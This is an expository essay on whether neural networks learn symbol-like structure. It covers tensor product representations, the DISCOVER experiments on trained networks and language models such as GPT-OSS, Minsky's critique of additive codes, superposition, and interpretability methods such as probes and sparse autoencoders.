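A network could also solve the problem with a separate vector for every pairing, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. But with 10,000 words and 50 positions, that would take 500,000 vectors, whereas tensor products need only 10,050. Separate vectors would also leave systematicity unexplained, because the vector for cats-as-subject would not determine the vector for cats-as-object.

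Tensor products can also be nested. Aydede describes how to encode "John loves Mary" by binding "loves" and "Mary" to their roles, adding the resulting products, and binding the sum to the role of predicate. The whole sentence can then fill a role in a longer one, such as "John loves Mary and Mike hates John". But each level of nesting multiplies the number of entries in the representation.

Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory, from 1990, keeps the vector size fixed. The network receives three vectors, such as those for A, "and", and B, passes them through a hidden layer a third the size of the input, and learns to reproduce all three at the output. The hidden pattern is then a compressed code for "A and B", which the network can take as one input when encoding a longer expression.

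### Whether a recoverable part can cause anything

In the mixed grid above, one can recover "cats" but cannot point to a separate part of the grid that holds it. *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* by Van Gelder distinguishes two styles of compositionality on this basis. Classical systems are concatenative, which means that writing down the sentence includes writing down the word "cats". Networks can be merely functional, which means that there is a reliable way to build the whole from its parts and to get the parts back, but the whole contains no copy of them. Van Gelder concluded that networks can have structured representations without implementing a classical language of thought.

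Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a part must be present to have any effect. As Aydede reports, they stipulated that something is a classical constituent only if it occurs whenever the whole occurs. "Cats" does not occur in the mixed grid, so on their view no process can respond to it. At best the grid represents a structured sentence without being structured itself, as a catalogue number can stand for a sentence without having a subject or an object.

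The arithmetic provides a good answer to this objection. Suppose a unit in the next layer adds half the top-left entry to half the top-right one. The object's contributions cancel, so the result is always the first number of the subject's vector. Changing the object does not affect this unit, but changing the subject from cats to dogs changes its value from 2 to 1. Every layer of a network computes weighted sums like this, so the subject can affect what happens next separately from the object, even though it has no place of its own in the grid. Fodor and McLaughlin could insist that the real causes are the four entries. But by the same reasoning the real causes in a computer are voltages, and they do not conclude that words in a computer's memory have no effects.

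Aydede treated the objection as an empirical claim that nobody had argued for, and in 1997 he considered it an open question whether networks could respond fully to structure that is only recoverable. But he thought van Gelder drew the wrong conclusion. Logicians can define conjunction by the operations it allows, including recovering the two parts, and writing the parts next to each other is only one notation. A network that met Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions would therefore have a language of thought, though of a new kind. Aydede declined to call it a mere implementation because the two conditions describe a family of systems, not one particular machine for a network to implement.

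I find this persuasive, and it greatly weakens the dilemma. If any network with structured representations counts as classical, then showing that a network is classical no longer shows that we can learn nothing new from it.

The models of the period did not settle the argument. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) notes that quite a number of them had appeared in answer to the challenge, but it was generally unclear whether they met it. Memmi, in *Connectionist Representations*, accepted that distributed codes make structure possible but judged their implicit form inadequate. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, argued that Smolensky's solution still did not work.

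Smolensky designed the tensor product by hand, so it showed that a network could bind words to roles but left open whether an ordinary network would learn to. In 1990 he suggested that networks might one day learn such representations themselves, but he thought the training methods of the time were too weak.

### Looking for tensor products in trained networks

Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos, Tal Linzen and Smolensky returned to that suggestion in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their method, DISCOVER, tests whether a formula can replace part of a trained network.

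One of their networks reads a list of letters, such as Q M Z, and writes it backwards. An encoder turns the list into a single vector, and a decoder turns that vector into the reversed list. The vector must therefore carry both the letters and their order. The researchers then fit the formula

encoding = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

to the encoder's vectors. Training adjusts the letter vectors f, the role vectors r, and the numbers in W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the real vector for each list. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the grid, and here they also shrink it from 400 numbers to 64. Finally, the researchers discard the encoder, give the formula's vectors to the original decoder, and count how often it writes the whole list correctly. They call the result the approximation accuracy.

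The formula needs a list of roles, and the experimenter has to supply it. For letters, McCoy and colleagues tried five schemes.

| Role scheme | Role of M in Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | Third from last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | One letter before it and two after | 21 |
| Wickelroles | Between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag-of-words | Present | 1 |

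Bag-of-words amounts to plain addition, so it serves as the hypothesis that the network ignores order.

With bidirectional roles, even the worst of ten trained copies of the reversing network had an approximation accuracy of 99.98%. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well. Left-to-right roles did poorly, although they also identify every list uniquely. This pattern makes sense for a network that has to output the last letter first.

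The full set of experiments covered three tasks: copying a list of up to six letters, reversing it, and interleaving it (taking letters alternately from the start and the end, so that Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z). Four kinds of network learned each task: a multilayer perceptron, a recurrent network, a standard Transformer (the design behind most language models), and a Transformer whose decoder had access to only one vector, so that vector had to hold the whole list. With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and network, and 97.3% for the one-vector Transformer on reversal.

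This formula is too rigid to fit just any set of encodings. With left-to-right roles, for example, the encoding of Q M Z, minus that of Q S, plus that of V S, has to equal the encoding of V M Z. Most ways of assigning vectors to lists would break this rule. Adding roles did not guarantee a better fit either, since the 729 Wickelroles always did worse than the 21 bidirectional roles.

The researchers also trained networks to sort letters into alphabetical order, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. Bag-of-words roles, which had failed on the other tasks, fitted these networks fairly well. So how much order a network encodes depends largely on what its task requires, and networks do not have tensor structure automatically.

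### Sentences in seven language models

A language model produces one vector per layer for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), rather than a single vector for the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues used the vectors at the full stop to represent the sentence, because a vector in these models can contain information only from earlier tokens, and the full stop is the first token that comes after the whole sentence. They studied five layers in each of seven models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b.

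To check that the full stop's vector encodes the sentence, they first trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from that vector. A reconstruction counted as correct only if every word was right. The decoder was always correct for sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", in every model and layer. It usually correctly reconstructed more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns, and more than half of the sentences with more complex grammar.

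The researchers then replaced the real vectors with ones computed from the formula. With roles for subject, verb and object, accuracy on the simple sentences stayed perfect. For lists, bidirectional roles worked about as well as the real vectors. A scheme in which each noun's role was the noun before it did much worse, even though it had 301 roles and the bidirectional scheme had only 12.

For complex sentences, bidirectional roles also worked better than roles based on grammar, which suggests that the full stop mainly encodes word order. The decoder was often more accurate on the formula's vectors than on the real ones it had trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 0.71 on the real vectors and 0.96 on the formula's. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors have the tensor structure plus some noise, and that the formula gives the same structure without the noise.

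That is plausible, but the formula also receives the correct words and positions directly, so it can restore details that the language model's own vector has blurred or lost. The improvement is good evidence that the decoder relies on tensor structure, but not that the original vector contained those details.

### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar in GPT-OSS

In the full-stop experiments, a separate decoder read the vectors, so the results did not show whether a language model itself uses this structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore studied one language model, GPT-OSS, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three kinds of grammatical change (active to passive, past to present, and statement to question). They kept the model's vectors for the fixed instructions but replaced the vectors for the rest of the input with vectors from the formula at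 every layer. GPT-OSS then had to produce the answer from these substitutes.

For this study they compared a different set of five role schemes. One was bag-of-words. The other four differed in whether a role was a position in the sequence or a task-specific position, such as "second letter in the list called x", and in whether each token's vector encoded only that token or also the earlier ones. The best scheme on all six tasks used task-specific roles and included the earlier tokens. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "helped" would also encode "the" and "spy", each with a role that records its relation to the verb.

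With this scheme, GPT-OSS did almost as well as with its own vectors. The largest drop in accuracy, on arithmetic, was 2.36%. In five of the six tasks, the winning scheme had more roles than its closest rival, which might have given it an unfair advantage. But on syllogisms it won with fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956).

### Moving an adjective

If an encoding is a sum of word-role pairs, an experimenter should be able to replace one pair with another. To change Q M Z into Q M U, McCoy and colleagues took the network's own vector, subtracted the formula's vector for Z in third place, and added the formula's vector for U in third place. This changed every number in the encoding by a precise amount. The letter networks then almost always behaved as if they had received the new list.

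The same method can change the structure of a sentence without changing its words. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", one can subtract "clever" as the subject's adjective and add it as the object's adjective. GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In the past-to-present task, the researchers moved modifiers the other way, from object to subject. After this edit, the model's output for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" should describe the economists as polite instead of the tourists.

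| Edit to GPT-OSS's vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replace one number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers | 0.978 |
| Change which function a program calls | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 0.958 |

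Over all 31 types of edit, the average was 0.903.

An edit might succeed by changing only an adjective's place in the word order. To check, McCoy and colleagues paired edits that move a word the same distance but between different grammatical positions. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth word to eighth. Moving it to the librarian in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" also takes it from fifth to eighth, but there the librarian is part of a phrase describing the tutor. If only word order mattered, the edit made for one sentence should work on the other.

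In the past-to-present task, each of these two edits worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other. The separation was weaker for relative clauses. When the adjective moved towards the start of the sentence, the wrong edit still worked 39% of the time in one direction and 61% in the other. GPT-OSS's encodings therefore depend on grammar, but in some constructions they also seem to depend on word order.

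The researchers also tested where the information is. When they edited only the word's own vectors, replacing the word still worked almost as well, but moving it to a new role worked much less often. So the identity of "polite" is mostly in the vectors for "polite", while the information that it describes the economists is spread over the vectors for other words too.

McCoy and colleagues call the structure implicit because nobody built it into the network. But "polite describes the economists" is represented by its own pattern, which an experimenter can subtract, and the later stages of GPT-OSS respond when that pattern changes. This content is therefore close to explicit for the network, although a person cannot see it without first fitting the formula. GPT-OSS also learned it without anyone assigning a module to adjectives.

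### Combinations the formula had not seen

A good fit does not prove that a network builds its pairs systematically. With enough capacity, the formula can learn a separate vector for each pair, so that cats-as-subject and cats-as-object have nothing in common. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out of the formula's training data. For example, the data might include the letter C in other places but never in third place. If the network encodes C and third place consistently, the formula should still predict the missing pair.

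They compared the results with a strong form of guessing, in which a formula that is correct on all the other pairs assigns the remaining letters to the remaining places at random. Three unseen pairs allow six arrangements, so this guess would get all three right one time in six.

They also tried the test on two networks whose structure they knew in advance. The formula fitted both well on familiar pairs. On unseen pairs, it succeeded with the network that used real tensor products but failed completely with the one with an unrelated vector for each pair.

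The formula scored well above guessing for every trained letter network except the standard Transformer on interleaving. It also scored well above guessing for the full stops of all seven language models, except at the first layer in some cases, and for GPT-OSS on every task but arithmetic. Success often depended on a penalty for using more dimensions than necessary. In preliminary tests on sentences in three of the models, accuracy was zero without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. For arithmetic with two unseen pairs, the penalty raised accuracy only from 0.08 to 0.43, still below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

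The test provides only limited evidence of systematicity because the unseen pairs were new to the formula but not to the network. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why anyone who can think one thought can also think its rearrangement. Networks often lack this ability. In experiments that Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic encodings only for combinations that occur in its training. If so, tensor structure can explain how a network handles two related sentences, but it doesn't guarantee that a network able to handle one can handle the other.

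### What the fit leaves open

Researchers choose the roles in all of these experiments. A poor fit counts against a scheme, but a good fit does not show that the network uses that scheme rather than another. For example, a network with left-to-right roles would also fit the bidirectional scheme, because bidirectional roles include left-to-right positions. The formula that DISCOVER fits also covers all the major proposals for binding in vectors as special cases, so its success supports them as a group but does not show which one the network uses. An earlier version of the method let the model find its own roles, but the 2026 experiments did not use it.

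DISCOVER also describes finished encodings, not the process that makes them. McCoy and colleagues compare this to describing the structure of a feather without explaining how feathers grow. The networks they studied usually have no built-in operation that computes a tensor product, and it is unknown how they arrive at vectors with this form. In addition, a short symbolic program could do all the tasks perfectly. That isn't true of ordinary conversation, which may rely much less on clean roles.

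A different method gives some independent support. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied a network trained on the board game Othello. Simple probes, which are small models that read information out of activations, can already recover the board state from this network. Lee and colleagues trained a probe with one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a matrix that binds the two. They could recover the simpler probes directly from this probe's parameters. The directions that had looked unrelated therefore shared a structure of squares and colours.

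### Whether symbols have won

Although McCoy and colleagues want to keep symbols in theories of thought, they deny that networks simply implement symbol systems, because the fit is close but not exact. They favour a view Smolensky proposed in 1988, which they call limitivism. On this view, networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice.

The imperfect scores are weaker evidence for this view than they seem. An edit can fail because GPT-OSS is only roughly symbolic, but also because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or because the formula did not train perfectly. The average score of 0.903 does not show which explanation is correct. The results fit limitivism but do not rule out an exact symbol system whose roles nobody has yet guessed.

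Griffiths and colleagues, who include McCoy, seem at first to argue the opposite. They point out that people once took abilities such as combining familiar ideas in new ways and producing new sentences as signs of symbols in the mind. Networks now have considerable ability to do both. For instance, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a grammatical structure not found in any sentence in its training data. These abilities alone therefore no longer show that human thought relies on symbols.

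Griffiths and colleagues separate two levels of explanation, following the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses to do so. They keep symbols at the computational level because language, mathematics and computer code are symbolic systems, and networks learn to use these systems by training on them. They say the case for symbols at the algorithmic level now needs new kinds of evidence, or a better understanding of how networks might implement symbols.

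DISCOVER provides evidence of that kind because it examines a network's encodings and not just its answers. The evidence supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that handling structure requires representations with parts, at least for these tasks, but it counts against the assumption that someone has to build the parts in. It does not show whether human brains use the same method, and McCoy and colleagues say that finding out would require brain recordings. It also does not show that networks could develop such structure without a symbolic culture to learn from, because the language models all trained on text that people had already arranged into subjects, verbs and objects.

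## Why added signals hide their parts, and when the parts can be recovered

A tensor product representation is a sum, yet anyone who has the role vectors can recover each word from it. In the late 1980s Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial-intelligence research, argued that a total usually doesn't show which numbers were added to produce it. Since the units of a network mostly add, he concluded that other systems could make only crude use of what a network had learned. He proposed building minds from many small networks that stay largely separate. His argument depends on his claim about addition, which simple arithmetic can test.

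### Minsky's objection

Minsky (1988), in *ONR Final Report 1988*, a report to the US Office of Naval Research, granted that networks learn by simple procedures, find useful generalisations and tolerate noise and damage. But he objected that a sum hides its parts. If a unit's total is 5, the contributions might have been 2 and 3, 4 and 1, or 9 and −4. The problem gets worse as connections become denser. A unit with two or three inputs resembles a node in a semantic network, but when a unit adds up thousands of inputs, it is very hard to tell which ones mattered.

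Other systems could then use the network only as a "black box", for its effects. This would limit them even if no person wanted to look inside. Suppose a planning program receives the output "dog" from the cat-and-dog classifier. It can't determine whether the ears or the muzzle led to that output, so it can't assess whether the output is reliable for a dog with unusual ears. It also can't extract the part that processes muzzles and reuse it in a horse detector.

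Minsky also worried about credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a system deserves credit for a success or blame for a mistake. When one of MYCIN's rules gives a bad answer, an expert can blame that rule and try a narrower version of it. Backpropagation assigns blame to every weight in a network, but the result is many small weight changes, none of which is a hypothesis that anyone could vary. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, observed that new hypotheses are hard to form when the old ones were never formulated. He expected this to slow learning once problems became complex enough.

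In the 1990 essay, Minsky finds the same fault in some symbolic systems. A logician can write "at least two of A, B, C and D are true" as a list of six pairs: A and B, or A and C, or A and D, and so on. Every symbol in the list is readable, but none of them stands for counting. Minsky thought that a representation needs parts of intermediate size, neither so large nor so small that they mean nothing by themselves. By that standard, replacing a network with symbols would not guarantee explicit content.

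### Insulation and the Society of Mind

Minsky's 1987 book *The Society of Mind* describes a mind as a collection of simple processes called agents, which form larger groups called agencies. No agent is intelligent by itself. Agencies need both connections and barriers between them, and Minsky calls the barriers insulation.

He illustrates the need for insulation with an imaginary animal. A mutated gene produces a substance that does two vital jobs, one in the heart and one in the brain. At first this helps the animal, and the gene spreads. But almost any later change that improves the substance for the heart makes it worse for the brain, so neither organ can improve much. A copying error that duplicates the gene removes this constraint. One copy can keep doing the old job while the other changes, and eventually each organ may have its own version.

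Minsky conjectured that networks could use the same trick. When learning gets stuck, a program would duplicate the hidden units that have substantial weights, alter one copy of each enough that it learns something different, and later delete the copies that had not become usefully different. He also warned that if a system makes too many copies and each learns something different, it breaks up into pieces that can't share what they have learned.

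To let insulated agencies work together, Minsky proposed that some agencies manage others. The managing agencies would use summaries from the agencies they manage, because the full details would overwhelm them. Most connections would therefore run between neighbouring levels of the hierarchy.

This design is modular, but each module, or agency, develops its own internal code. Minsky expected agencies to use one another without representing how the others produce their effects, much as a driver can use a gearbox without understanding gears. An agency might build a rough model of another, mostly from its outward behaviour. *The Society of Mind* also proposes signals called polynemes, which activate corresponding items in several agencies at once. A polyneme might activate a colour in one agency and a shape in another, without giving either access to the other's code.

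Insulation therefore addresses interference more directly than it addresses opacity. It lets the heart and the brain improve separately, but insulating an unreadable module does not make it readable. If anything makes the design intelligible, it is the summaries. Minsky expected signals to become more abstract and significant at higher levels, but he also expected incomprehensible representations at every level of the mind.

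### Several sums of the same parts

The parts can't be recovered from a single total, but a layer of a network computes many totals from the same inputs. In the mixed grid for "cats chase dogs", for example, every entry was the sum or difference of one number from each word, yet both words could be recovered from the whole grid.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point geometrically. When two features lie along the axes of a plane, each has its own unit. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back restores the original code. A unit that responds to several features therefore does not by itself show that those features can no longer be separated.

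Minsky's premise becomes a serious problem when there are more parts than sums. Researchers call this superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Some of the features' directions must then overlap.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose two hidden units have to represent three features: pointy ears, a long muzzle and slit pupils. Each feature has a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two.

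- Pointy ears: (1, 0)
- Long muzzle: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Slit pupils: (−0.5, −0.87)

An animal's vector is the sum of the directions for the features it has. We read a feature by multiplying the animal's vector by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. Each direction gives 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others. A threshold then turns negative readings into zero.

| Animal | Features present | Vector | Readings (ears, muzzle, pupils) | After the threshold |
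|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston terrier | Ears | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| German shepherd | Ears, muzzle | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Cat | Ears, pupils | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5, −1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Fox | All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Pug | None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With only one feature present, the thresholded readings are exact, and Shi and colleagues note that this holds at any strength. With two equally strong features, the readings identify both, but at half strength, because each feature subtracts half its strength from the other's reading. If the strengths differ too much, the weaker feature disappears. For example, ears at 1 and a muzzle at 0.4 give a muzzle reading of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the threshold removes.

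Both errors can be corrected by subtracting the lowest of the three pre-threshold readings from each reading and dividing the results by 1.5. The German shepherd's 0.5, 0.5 and −1 become 1, 1 and 0, which is correct. This works for any strengths as long as at least one feature is absent, so the threshold was discarding information that was still in the vector.

The fox's three directions cancel, leaving the same vector as a pug, so no method of reading can separate the two. Adding an equal amount of all three features never changes the sum. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses this triangle for red, green and blue, and finds that a dark red and a medium salmon get the same vector. If every colour may contain at most two of the three, the vector determines the colour, but salmon and white are no longer allowed. The paper's general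 criterion for thresholded readings of features that are either on or off also gives a limit of two for the triangle.

### Why a network would share dimensions

An even smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows why a network might combine features despite the risk of such confusions. Pointy ears add 1 to a single unit's value and a long muzzle subtracts 1, so a positive value means ears and a negative value means a muzzle. The reading fails only when both are present, because they cancel and neither is detected.

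If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, sharing the unit gives an expected squared error of 2p². Using the unit for ears alone and always reporting that the muzzle is absent gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, for example, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 with the dedicated unit.

Training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), published on the AI company Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct five features after passing them through two hidden units. Errors on some features were weighted more heavily than errors on others. When the features were often present together, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the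 other three. When the features were rare, it kept more of them, at overlapping angles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that common and important features tend to get directions that overlap less with others, while rare ones can be packed together with less error.

A builder could try to prevent this by giving every feature its own unit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, reports that such networks have proved difficult to build and suggests that they may be impractical without orders of magnitude more computing power.

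### How many features fit

The general condition comes from writing out one reading. If fⱼ is the strength of feature j and wⱼ is its direction, with length 1, then

reading of feature i = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other features. The added term is the interference. It stays small if few features are active at once and their directions are nearly orthogonal, meaning close to right angles. For example, suppose that no overlap is larger than 0.05 and that five features are fully active. The reading of an absent feature can't exceed 0.25, and that of an active one can't fall below 0.8, so a threshold between the two always gives the right answer.

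High-dimensional spaces have room for many such directions. In a plane, the largest overlap among three directions is at least 0.5, and the triangle achieves this limit. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the same formula gives a lower limit of about 0.03. An arrangement that reached this limit would let a thresholded reader identify any combination of up to 17 active features.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that for well-spread directions, the number of active features that is safe in every combination grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions. Most combinations cause less trouble than the worst one, so if features are active at random, the safe number can grow almost in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the logarithm of the number of features.

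The number of dimensions needed also depends on how the features are read. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), Garg and colleagues prove that for a purely linear reader, this number grows nearly with the square of the number of active features, so doubling the active features requires about four times the dimensions. A program that searches for the smallest set of features that would explain the vector needs only about twice as many. They also find that adding a threshold to a linear reader, which is roughly how a network layer reads, does not help much. An outside program that knows the directions could in principle recover combinations that the network's own next layer could not.

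### Minsky's own shared wires

Minsky knew that signals can share a channel and still be separable. *Connection Lines*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, describes a scheme that Calvin Mooers invented in 1946. Each sending agent excites five out of ten wires, and each receiving agent responds only when all five wires in its own combination are excited. Ten wires allow 252 such combinations, but two or more messages sent at once can also activate receivers they weren't meant for.

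Minsky calculated that if 100 agents sent at once, each using about 50 of 10,000 wires, the chance of wrongly activating any particular receiver would be less than one in a trillion. This estimate is conservative, since about 39% of the wires would be on, and the chance that 50 given wires are all among them is roughly one in 10²⁰. Like superposition, the scheme works because few agents are active at once and their sets of wires overlap little.

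Minsky nevertheless thought it a bad idea to choose the wires at random. In *Distributed Memory*, the next section of the book, he objects that no single wire would then mean anything, so one agency would find it very hard to learn how to exploit another. He expected small groups of wires in the brain to have meanings of their own. This objection is better than the one about totals, because here Minsky grants that the information gets through and questions how the receiver could learn the code.

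### The shared vector in a transformer

In transformers, the answer to that question is that the senders and receivers are trained together. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP. Each component takes a rescaled copy of the residual stream, computes a new vector of the same length, and adds it to the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, the final vector for a token is the sum of a starting vector and 96 contributions, all stored in the same 1,600 numbers.

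A component in a late layer can use something specific that an early layer computed without undoing the whole sum. If its reading weights are r and the earlier contributions are o₁, o₂ and so on, it receives r · o₁ + r · o₂ + … from them. When r lines up with one contribution, say o₁, and is nearly orthogonal to the rest, the result is close to r · o₁.

For instance, a text might mention "Ann Lopez" and later return to "Ann". An attention component in an early layer can add a pattern to the vector for "Lopez" which records that the previous word was "Ann". At the second "Ann", an attention component in a later layer matches that pattern and makes "Lopez" more likely as the next word. Researchers call the later component an induction head and have found such heads in many transformers. Experiments by McCoy and colleagues also suggest that a model can use individual patterns within its vectors,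 because moving the pattern for an adjective in GPT-OSS's vectors changed what the model wrote.

The parts of a network can therefore use each other's knowledge. Gradient descent adjusts what the early component writes and what the late one reads at the same time, because both affect the same error. The two components still exploit each other in Minsky's sense, since neither has any record of how the other works. But unlike his agencies, they share a code, and it formed without anyone having to divide the network into insulated modules.

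### What remains of the objection

Minsky's forecast has not held up well. He expected homogeneous networks to fail as problems grew, though he allowed that they might fail only on problems larger than anyone would need to solve. A transformer repeats one layer design throughout, and a single model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems. However, a transformer also keeps a separate vector for each token, which gives it something like the short-term memory he said networks needed, so it is not quite the unstructured network he had in mind.

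The argument from the heart and the brain still holds, but only as a matter of degree. In the triangle, adding pointy ears to an animal's vector lowers the reading for a long muzzle by 0.5, so changing one feature always disturbs the other. With an overlap of 0.03, the disturbance is usually negligible. Duplicating units would reduce it further, but researchers have to measure whether divided networks develop parts with separate jobs.

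His claim about stored knowledge is stronger. The 1990 essay says that the knowledge in a network's coefficients, or weights, is not accessible outside the network. Later layers of a transformer take activations as input. If an early layer's output encodes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a later layer can use this fact, but it cannot search the early layer's weights to list what they would produce for other landmarks. MYCIN, by contrast, could search its own rules this way.

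Superposition also makes the weights harder to interpret, even for someone who has all of them. In the triangle, the effective weight from a long muzzle to the reading for pointy ears is −0.5. This is only a by-product of fitting three features into two dimensions, although it looks like a rule that long muzzles count against pointy ears. A later article on the Transformer Circuits Thread calls such connections interference weights, and suggests that researchers' ability to analyse a whole network at all may depend on whether they can ignore them.

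Outside systems also lack the directions that the network's own layers learn in training. All the recovery guarantees depend on the reader already having these directions, and Shi and colleagues treat finding unknown directions as a separate problem with its own requirements. A program that was trained separately from the classifier and receives only its two hidden values still faces Minsky's black box until someone works out the directions, either by testing known features one at a time or by using a tool such as a sparse autoencoder.

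## Reading content out of a network that was not built to be read

Anyone who has only a trained network's hidden values needs a key to read them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have several ways of finding one. Some methods show only that information is present in the hidden values. Others test whether the network uses that information, or trace how it leads to an answer.

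### Probes and the presence of information

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. To make one, a researcher collects a network's activations for many labelled inputs, such as animals with and without pointy ears, and trains the weights to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new inputs, the activations contain information about ears.

The cat-and-dog classifier has two hidden values, A and B. A plus half of B is at least 0.75 for every combination of features that includes pointy ears and at most 0.5 for every other combination, so a probe with a threshold of 0.6 can always tell whether pointy ears are present. A probe for a long muzzle can use B alone, with a threshold of 0.45.

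No linear probe can detect slit pupils from these two values. The Boston terrier, which has round pupils, is at (0.6, 0.3). That point lies inside a triangle formed by three animals with slit pupils: the ordinary cat at (1.1, 0.1), a fold-eared cat at (0.5, 0) and the fox at (0.7, 0.9). A weighted sum of the two values can't be lower at a point inside a triangle than at all three corners, so any linear probe that classifies those three animals correctly will misclassify the terrier. But each combination of features has its own pair of values, so a lookup table would get every animal right. When a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that is harder to read.

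A more powerful probe can compute the content itself instead of reading it from the network. A large enough network could learn to output the factors of 91 from its digits, but this wouldn't make the factors explicit in the digits. A linear probe computes little more than weighted sums, which are also the first thing a network's next layer computes. Success with a linear probe is therefore good evidence that the content is easy for the network to read.

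A probe's ability to detect a property is not evidence that the network uses it. The classifier's output is A minus 0.9 times B, where A and B are hidden values, so adding 0.9 to A and 1 to B leaves the output unchanged. If the hidden values for large animals were shifted in this way, a probe could detect an animal's size even though size made no difference to the answer.

### Changing the activations

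To test whether a network uses some content, a researcher can change the activations that seem to carry it and see what happens to the output. McCoy and colleagues did this when they moved adjectives in GPT-OSS. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that such tests have an important advantage because they are separate from the explanation, so the output can show that the explanation is wrong.

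In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this kind of test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the probabilities for the last word changed, but only if they made the edit at the line break. This suggests that the features have a separate causal role at that point, as a plan for the rhyme.

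Interventions are weaker evidence about what a direction stands for. If two properties nearly always occur together, changing a direction that stands for one may have the same effect as changing a direction that stands for the other. Interventions may also put the model into states it never reaches by itself. In many of their experiments, for example, Lindsey and colleagues set features to a negative multiple of their original values.

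### A dictionary of features

Probes can find only what someone has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders produce a list of candidate features without labelled examples. In the basic version, an encoder assigns a strength to each entry in a large dictionary of directions, and a decoder adds up the directions at those strengths:

x̂ = Σ aᵢdᵢ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

Here x is the network's activation vector, x̂ is the reconstruction, dᵢ is the unit-length direction of entry i, and aᵢ is that entry's strength, which can't be negative. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets its weight.

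The loss has no term for meaning. Šekrst and Geld note that the loss would be just as low if nobody could understand the entries. A person or a language model labels an entry later by describing what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tested such labels on crosscoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders. A second language model was given a label, ten of the feature's strongest examples and 15 random ones, and judged which examples fit the label. On average, it accepted at least 88% of the strong examples and rejected at least 88% of the random ones. These scores are good, but the test is fairly easy, because a label could also pass if it described something that merely accompanies what the feature responds to. For example, the label "horse" would score well for a feature that responds to the watermark on horse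 pictures.

The penalty can also distort the dictionary by favoring entries that stand for combinations of features. In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, pointy ears are (1, 0), a long muzzle is (−0.5, 0.87), and the German shepherd is their sum, (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with one entry per feature reconstructs this vector exactly, using two entries at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the dictionary has a spare entry, training can turn it into (0.5, 0.87), meaning "pointy ears and a long muzzle". The reconstruction is still exact but needs only one entry, so the penalty falls to λ and the loss falls with it.

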